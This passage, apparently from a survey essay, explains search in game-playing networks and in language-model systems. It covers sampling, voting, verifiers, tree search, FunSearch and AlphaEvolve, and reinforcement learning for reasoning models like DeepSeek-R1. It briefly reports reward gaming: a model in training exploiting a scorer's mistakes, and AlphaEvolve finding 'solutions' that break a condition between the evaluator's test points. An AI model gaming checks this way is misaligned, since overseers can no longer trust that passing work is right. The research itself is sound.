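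In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the network also considers a second line of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave roughly even odds to two first moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as expected if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network and found that its top two moves depended on largely separate internal features, with an average overlap of about 7%. They interpreted this as parallel reasoning about the candidates, though comparing two moves is far less than searching a tree of five million positions.

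The network can also find the right move and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final layer did not. The look-ahead worked as usual in these puzzles, but the later layers shifted the ranking toward safer moves. Steering the network's activity away from safety led it to solve 71.7% of them. Lin and colleagues describe a position where White can give checkmate immediately, but the network gave 36% to a pawn capture and 29% to the checkmate.

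Even a tiny external search would fix most of these mistakes. In 97% of Sandmann and colleagues' cases, the network's own value output rated the position after the right move better than the position after the move it chose, so comparing those two positions would have been enough. The search therefore seems mainly to help the program use its existing judgement rather than replace it.

More training can fix some of them too. Miłosz and colleagues had a Leela network play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning, and its success rate on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%. Training only on puzzles raised puzzle scores the most but made the network about 260 Elo points weaker in games. This is a reason for caution about the look-ahead studies, which rely on puzzles.

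### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), described these games as part of a pattern. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps for a while, until general methods that use more computing power do better. He named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from more computing power. Deep Blue's victory dismayed researchers who had tried to make computers play chess as people do, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. On this view, calling a system brute force is hardly a criticism, because the methods that make the best use of computing power outperform the others.

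AlphaGo Zero fits the lesson well. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within its first day of training.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity was still involved, much of it now in designing the networks. Results from AlphaGo Zero support him too. In tests on identical training data, two design changes made by people improved its play: a better type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish while searching fewer positions, so the amount of search did not decide the result. Sutton's lesson holds up better as a claim about learning than as an argument for searching more moves.

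### What the games leave out

Most of what Deep Blue did can fairly be called brute force. The term only partly fits AlphaZero's play, because its network guides the search and plays respectably with little searching. The term also applies to the training. AlphaGo Zero's longest run took 29 million games, which at 1,600 simulations a move and roughly 200 moves a game comes to about nine trillion simulations. No person learns Go that way. Still, the training produced knowledge of Go that worked in new positions, which a list of nine trillion failed attempts would not provide.

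That knowledge is narrow, however. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Each game needed its own network and training run.

DeepMind's programmers also gave AlphaGo Zero perfect knowledge of the rules. In every position it had a complete list of legal moves and could work out exactly what each would do, and a fixed procedure determined the winner at the end. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of what moves do, but it still trained on games with a definite score. Because the rules of a board game fix every constraint before play begins, board games are very good for testing how well a system searches but almost useless for testing whether it can find the constraints itself.

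## Searching over a language model's outputs

A search over an LLM's outputs depends heavily on how good the model's suggestions are and how the system decides which to keep, because an LLM can write almost anything and there is often no quick way to tell whether the result is right. In chess, by contrast, a program can list every legal move, and the rules determine who has won.

All the methods below rely on randomness to get different answers from the model. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software can take the most likely token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to its probability. With random draws, the model usually answers the same question somewhat differently on each run.

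| Method | What it generates | What it keeps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Separate answers | An answer that passes a check | No answer is right, or a wrong one passes |
| Majority voting | Separate answers | The most common answer | The model's favourite answer is wrong |
| Best-of-N | N separate answers | The one another model scores highest | The scoring model overrates a wrong answer |
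| Tree search | Partial answers, step by step | The most promising partial answers | A good start looks bad, or the tree grows too fast |
| Evolutionary search | New versions of earlier programs | The best-scoring programs | The score has a loophole |

### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and each attempt starts afresh. It gets any one attempt wrong with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

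```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If p is 1%, it takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of a correct answer. If p is one in a million, it takes about three million. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

Repeated sampling can make up for a model's unreliability only if the model already makes the right answer fairly likely. Suppose the model chooses among 100,000 tokens and the answer is 20 tokens long. There are 10^100 possible strings of that length, so a program that picked tokens at random would have no realistic chance of finding the right one. A model that finds it once in a hundred attempts has done nearly all of the narrowing down of possible answers before the search begins.

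Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The older Pythia models solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts.

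In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from a batch of samples. If C of N samples are right, the estimate is the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a right one:

```
pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)
```

With two right answers among ten samples, for example, pass@3 comes to 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p for a whole test greatly overestimates coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the published samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model was right 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Switching to another model gave limited help, since Llama and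 Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems. In a separate set of 500 software issues, Iyengar found 26 that none of 175 software agents had fixed.

### Voting and scoring

If there is no test to run, the simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote, in which the system collects many answers and submits the most common one. This works well when the model's mistakes differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and ten different wrong answers 7% of the time each, a large vote will almost certainly choose the right one. But if one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, a larger vote makes that answer more likely to win. Voting is therefore unreliable when the model gives the right answer less often than a wrong one.

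In 2024 this made most of the extra samples useless on mathematics problems that had no automatic check. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in success rate from any method of choosing an answer was from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this problem the generation-verification gap and defines it as pass@k minus the success rate of the answers the system submits.

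Small models still show a sizeable gap between voting and perfect selection. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew only four answers per problem. Picking a correct answer whenever one was among the four would have beaten voting by 6 points on school word problems, 12 on competition mathematics and 18 on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

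Best-of-N picks an answer with a scoring model instead of a vote. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score each step. People can label steps as good or bad to train a process reward model, but this is slow, so developers often automate the labeling. They count a step as good if an LLM can get from there to the right answer within a fixed number of tries.

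A scoring model can pick out a right answer that appears only once, which a vote cannot do. But a larger N also creates more chances that a wrong answer gets a high score. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the system's accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be high or low. One combined scoring system reached between 86% and 93% on competition mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached only about 43%, while asking a single LLM whether each answer was acceptable gave 46% to 49%.

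### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier that rejects most wrong answers can still accept more wrong answers than right ones if the model is rarely right. Suppose the model is right 1% of the time, and the verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier passes all 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so the first answer it accepts has only about a 17% chance of being right.

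Further sampling doesn't help, because the new answers contain the same mixture. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a right answer after N samples:

```
success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

Here a is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts a sample, right or wrong. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0595. The chance of success is 8% after ten samples and 17% after either a hundred or a million. With a perfect verifier, it would be 63% after a hundred samples and would keep rising.

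For the first accepted answer to be right 95% of the time in this example, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 1,900. Developers could instead keep the original verifier and reach the same 95% by improving the model until it was right half the time. Long searches for rare correct answers therefore need a nearly perfect verifier, which is a large part of why formal proof checkers are appealing.

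*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated a ceiling on what resampling can achieve, using short programming tasks. The researchers sampled programs from each model until one passed the few tests that came with the task, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained no decimals. Programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many times they were resampled.

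Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are best if accepting a buggy program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. The answer was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computing were free. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so passes on later attempts came mostly from hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

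A fixed set of tests also catches a smaller share of a better model's mistakes. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but a verifier that was good enough for one model may still not be good enough for its successor.

Verifiers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected solutions listed as correct. This is less serious when the system can try again. If it has only one attempt, using a verifier can lower its success rate. In one case that Iyengar examined, filtering a software agent's work through an LLM cut the share of fixed issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

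### Language models as verifiers

Most work doesn't come with a proof checker or tests, so developers increasingly ask an LLM to do the checking. This is most promising where checking is easier than solving. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that require looking things up on the web. In one, the task is to identify a video game from 1992 that belongs to a particular series. The first game in the series appeared in a record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game requires searching through many candidates, but checking a candidate only requires looking up a few facts.

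GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, got 16% of questions right with one attempt. With 32 attempts, it found the right answer at least once on 67% of questions, but a vote among the 32 was right only 40.8% of the time. Zeng and colleagues then had the same model check its answers by looking them up, which took about 18 tool calls per answer, compared with about 75 to find one. With eight attempts and these checks, it got 45% right, using far fewer tool calls than the 32 attempts did.

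A model that only rereads its own work does much worse. Agrawal and colleagues had a stronger model choose among a weaker model's four answers, and it beat the vote by 3.5 to 5.9 points, depending on the test. When the weaker model chose, with the same instructions, it scored 2.2 to 3.3 points below the vote. This is probably because GLM-4.5 gained new evidence from the web, while a model rereading its own answers has only the knowledge that produced the mistakes.

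Adding more judges fails for a similar reason if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar used verdicts from eight LLM judges on more than 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts improved the final success rate by up to 4.8 points. Asking one judge repeatedly is even less useful. *FUSE* (2026) proves that averaging its verdicts removes the randomness but doesn't change its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

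These judges were not the strongest models of 2026, but stronger systems also show a gap between producing a successful attempt and choosing one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled every attempt from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of agents working at a computer's command line. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded. Their system, in which an LLM compares attempts and chooses the best, succeeded on 86.5%.

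In one example from Kwok and colleagues, two attempts both made a slow database query faster. The successful one waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other created a new database for its test and never checked the real one. An ordinary LLM judge gives a single whole-number score, so it often rates two such attempts equally. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the LLM gives each, so a slight preference still affects the result.

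A system can also reserve an expensive check, such as an expert's reading, for doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a cheap verifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and uses the expensive check on the rest. This saves little if most scores fall between the thresholds.

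### Tree search over partial answers

The methods so far use only complete answers, so the model finishes each answer even if it made a mistake in the second line. Tree search divides the answer into steps, such as the lines of a calculation. The model generates several possible next steps, a verifier scores each partial answer, and the search continues from those with the highest scores.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step. If it keeps four and tries four continuations of each, a ten-step solution requires at most 160 evaluations, compared with about a million (4^10) for searching every path. But it permanently discards the rest, so it cannot return to a correct approach that looked unpromising at first. Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, can go back. But with text, it tends to use most of its computation on the first few steps and generate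 the rest of the answer in a single unchecked attempt.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, tried a compromise called width-limited tree search. It caps the number of partial answers at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can no longer expand anything earlier, but it can still move back and forth among the later partial answers. They compared the methods on two sets of mathematics, coding and logic problems, one for each model:

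| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Tokens per problem | Qwen3-14B: correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.6% | – | 31.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | 54.3% | 15,100 | 38.8% | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 10,400 | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% | 65,100 | 41.2% | 115,400 |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4% | 21,300 | 45.7% | 29,700 |

Monte Carlo tree search beat best-of-N by only about two points while using three to four times as many tokens. The width-limited version did clearly better, though the token counts exclude the tokens the verifier processes, which are considerable when it scores every step. Tree search has helped language models much less than it helped Go programs, probably because a partial argument is hard to score. A step can look sensible and lead nowhere, and the verifier has not been trained on millions of finished examples,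 as Go programs have, to predict what usually follows.

Tree search is also of little use when the problem statement leaves out something essential. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles that they could solve only by asking questions, such as a murder case with five suspects to question. Tree search did not consistently improve the performance of the models of the time, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor questions and unreliable verifiers.

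### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search builds on earlier attempts by keeping the best and generating variations on them. FunSearch (Google DeepMind, 2023) uses an LLM to vary computer programs. Its best-known result concerns finding the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of three in every coordinate. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points and so 2^6561 possible collections, far too many to try.

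FunSearch doesn't ask the LLM for a collection of points. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) and *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describe the procedure:

1. A person writes a program with one part missing, a function that gives each point a priority.
2. The LLM writes this function.
3. The program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one, unless it would complete a forbidden trio.
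4. An evaluator counts the points in the resulting set, and the system stores the function with its score.
5. The LLM sees some of the better functions and writes a new one.

After many rounds, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). The check is exact, so it didn't matter that most of the LLM's suggestions were bad.

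Searching among programs has an advantage over searching among sets, because a short program can describe only a set with some regularity, and the best sets are often regular. People can also read the program. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that FunSearch's solutions helped them discover symmetries. They then restricted the search to sets with those symmetries and got better results.

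DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed FunSearch in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison of the two systems. FunSearch needed millions of samples to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code and did not benefit from larger LLMs. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, and it benefits from stronger models. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on it in several.

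Part of the drop in samples comes from moving some of the search into the programs the LLM writes. For these problems, AlphaEvolve usually has the LLM write a program that searches for a good construction for perhaps 100 seconds, starting from the best one so far. One LLM call can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely tend to score best early in a run, before programs that make small refinements overtake them.

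The quality of the LLM still matters. On an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost only a few dollars in total. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, another kind of point set, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

Human knowledge also helps the search. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve at first got stuck on Nikodym sets much larger than the smallest known ones. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it eventually found sets of about that size. It also did much better for users who were experts on the problem.

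The evaluator is again the weak point. When the evaluator tested a condition only at selected values, AlphaEvolve sometimes found a "solution" that broke the condition between those values. The system also struggles if the score doesn't rise gradually as a solution improves, because the score then doesn't indicate which changes help. In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to look for, and was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Other AI systems went much further in 2026.

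In both systems, a person designed the loop and the LLM only generates proposals. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a newer design in which the LLM runs the search, choosing which past attempts to look at and what to try next, while a separate verifier scores the attempts.

### Which of these is brute force?

One way to judge whether a system relies on brute force is to measure how much of its success remains with a single attempt. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, so only about 0.3% of its success remains. Each attempt was also made without using earlier failures. Brute force is a fair description, even if each guess is far better than random characters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 keeps 28% of its success on software issues with one attempt instead of 250. Llama-3.1-8B keeps 73% of what it achieves with best-of-N, and calling that brute force would be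 an exaggeration.

FunSearch is harder to classify because it took millions of samples but also needed a generator whose suggestions were much better than chance. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes its method as enumerative search, a form of generate-and-test, with nothing specific to the mathematics. But FunSearch's developers also looked for some related sets using a SAT solver, random changes to programs and a different LLM, and none of these found them. If only the number of attempts mattered, the random changes should have worked too.

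AlphaEvolve does a great deal of brute-force search, mostly inside the programs that the LLM writes. The LLM decides how to search, like a mathematician who writes a program to look for examples. Counting only LLM samples therefore leaves out the search done by those programs, while counting all the constructions tried leaves out the LLM's role in deciding how to search.

The sceptical commenter's premise, that an LLM with search gets its results by trying many candidates, is therefore true of some systems and false of others. Some of the apparent benefit of extra attempts can also come from having cut the first one short. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, a limit of 4,096 tokens per mathematics problem, and it got 59% right. Having the model check and repair about half of its answers raised this to 76.3%. Doubling the limit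 on the first attempt, without any checking, gave 76% and used 28% fewer tokens than checking and repair, because many of the original failures were answers cut off by the limit.

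## Reasoning models and search written out as text

A reasoning model can search without any program around it. Before answering, it writes a long chain of thought, and in that text it can try an idea, check it, give up on it and try another. In this invented example, the task is to make 50 from 2, 3, 7 and 8, using each number once:

```
50 is 2 × 25, so try to make 25 from 3, 7 and 8.
3 × 8 + 7 = 31. 3 × 7 + 8 = 29. 3 + 7 + 8 = 18.
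None of these works. Go back and start from a large product.
7 × 8 = 54, so 2 and 3 have to make 4. They make 1, 5 or 6.
Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, not 54. So 2 and 3 have to make 6.
2 × 3 = 6, and 56 − 6 = 50. Each number appears once.
Answer: 7 × 8 − 2 × 3
```

The third line backtracks from a dead end, because 3, 7 and 8 cannot make 25. The fifth line corrects a mistake. There are 7,680 ways to order four numbers, choose three operations and place the brackets (many of them equivalent), and this trace covers fewer than ten.

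The text the model has written is the only record of what has failed, and no separate program stores the search tree or decides when to turn back. The model takes this text into account whenever it picks the next token, so later attempts can build on earlier ones, unlike in repeated sampling.

### One training step

Developers encourage this behaviour with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained a version called R1-Zero. They started from a base model, meaning an LLM that has only learned to predict text, and repeated the following step:

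1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A simple program gives each answer 1 point if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Answers also earn points for using the required format.)
3. The software works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group, a number called its advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
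```

4. The software adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far the model can move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

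Each response is graded only on its final answer, so every token in a correct response gets the same credit, including the tokens in its dead ends. In the example above, "7 × 8 = 54" would get as much credit as the correction that followed. But over millions of responses, uncorrected mistakes mostly appear in incorrect responses and corrections appear more often in correct ones, so the training should make checking more common.

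R1-Zero's training seems to have had this effect. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its answers became much longer, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering its work.

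The finished R1, which had further training to make its writing more readable, also uses more tokens on harder problems. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Guo and colleagues argue that backtracking uses tokens better than voting does. Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. GPT-4o does not write long chains of thought, but it is also a different model from R1, so the gap could have other causes. R1-Zero's improvement over its own base model is better evidence for their claim.

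External search still improves results. A vote raised R1's own score to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 answers was right on 90% of the problems. A chain of thought can get stuck on a bad idea, and a new chain doesn't inherit it. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 64.0% with one chain to 75.4% with a vote among 32, using about thirty times as many tokens.

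### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero more directly. The team had the model divide its answers into marked steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps, using a second model to predict which partial answers would succeed. They then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process.

Guo and colleagues report that this method was hard to scale up. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so they capped the number at each step, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre approach. The second model guided every step, so its mistakes affected everything the system wrote, and it was hard to train well. AlphaGo had improved because its judgement of positions kept getting better, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text.

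Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had three complaints about process reward models, which score each step. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, and automatic labels may be poor. A model in training also learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The team therefore used fixed rules to mark mathematics and code, and looked only at the final result. They did not rule out the other methods. They found that process reward models were good at picking the best of several answers, and that tree search could help a model that had already been trained.

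Their method needed a good generator to start with. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights failed because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. The larger base model that worked had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code. Its training data also included web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of its reasoning from those answers. As a check, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions. Copying other reasoning models therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the base model might already have had the ability.

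### New abilities or sharper old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that possibility by giving base models many attempts at each problem. On mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They ran similar comparisons on programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds.

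One of their experiments followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 competition problems:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model more likely to give some solutions it could already produce, but made others too rare to find. By contrast, imitating a stronger model's worked solutions let a model solve more problems.

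The narrowing is less consistent than this summary suggests. Three of the six training algorithms they compared left Qwen2.5-7B very slightly ahead of its base version at 256 attempts on the same 821 problems. The narrowing may also depend on model size. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on AIME, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did.

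Another objection is that a model given many attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved. But the solution they showcase contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model first gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible and starts again. Its last attempt reaches the right answer, 73, but adds the ownership figures up to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

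*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an answer as correct only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that, by this measure, training helps at every number of attempts.

Other researchers looked for problems that the base model could not solve at all. ProRL, a 2025 method, continues the training for much longer, and its developers reported gains on such problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's results on puzzles about shapes made of letters, where the base model did poorly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept improving on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off on others.

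Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test based on Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape. They invented a new programming language for it so that no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B solved none of 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training failed to improve the model because every answer in every group failed. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to all-or-nothing marking. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

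Whether that counts as a new ability depends on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term "capability expansion" for problems that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this makes expansion nearly impossible, because an LLM gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. But Qwen3-4B failed 12,800 times in a row on the Manufactoria puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000. Improving from that rate to near certainty is, for any practical purpose, a new ability.

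### What later work has settled

Experiments from late 2025 and 2026 largely reconcile the two sides. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The base models learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable on problems of that length but did not increase the share they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training them on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised that share on the longer problems by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

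Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* why ordinary training can seem to add nothing. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem cannot raise the 256-attempt score. It can only make the model's answers more alike, which makes rare solutions to other problems less likely. They tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training and found that it began to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number.

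Some of those changes could be luck, since a problem with a success rate of one in 500 survives 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Their other experiment is more convincing. When they trained the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight, its 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (They penalised wrong answers directly, so groups of failures still taught the model something.)

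A few solutions from a stronger model can also help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on competition mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average 256-attempt score by 0.5 points. The score rose by 9.8 points when they added three rounds of help, each with a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the small model's ability. The new ideas may have come from the stronger model, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning discovers them alone.

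The standard method mostly sharpens small models on familiar kinds of mathematics, but it can also produce new abilities on problems just beyond what a model can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism, in which training makes each simple step reliable enough for the model to complete long combinations of steps that it could not finish before. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 20 steps in a row about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 82% of the time. Researchers have mostly run these experiments on models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so it is still unclear how much the largest models gain.

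Even pure sharpening weakens the objection that reasoning models rely on brute force, though sometimes only a little. On three of Chen and colleagues' four tests, one attempt after standard training did about as well as two attempts by the base model. But the base model's two attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. A trained model that gets the answer on its first attempt doesn't need a verifier at the time of use, because the verifier was used during training.

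### The missing assessor

In early 2025 a forum post, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, argued that the human brain has one part that generates thoughts and another that assesses them, while an LLM has only the generator. The lack of an assessor would matter most for sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before and a single mistake ruins the rest. The post allowed that LLMs might manage some assessment without a special part for it, but said the "million trillion dollar question" was whether they could do so well enough.

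The claim about the parts is broadly right. R1 uses the same weights to propose a step and to criticise it. Some reinforcement learning methods also train a second model to predict the reward, but DeepSeek's method doesn't.

But a model can correct itself without a separate part for doing so. The post illustrates the progress with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. An early version of GPT-4 guessed at once and was wrong. A version from June 2023 wrote out its reasoning, but usually failed because nothing caught its mistakes. DeepSeek's R1 checked its conclusion and went back when the check failed. The post estimated that such models could manage four consecutive steps. The writer admitted that this number was arbitrary, and it is hard to reconcile with R1's solutions to competition problems.

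A model's assessment of its own work is most useful when a mistake produces a visible contradiction, or when the model can check an answer by a different route from the one that produced it. In the problem about the 900 residents, the base model caught a negative number of people but missed the two slips that led to a believable answer. Agrawal and colleagues' weaker models also judged their own answers poorly, doing worse than a simple vote when they chose among them.

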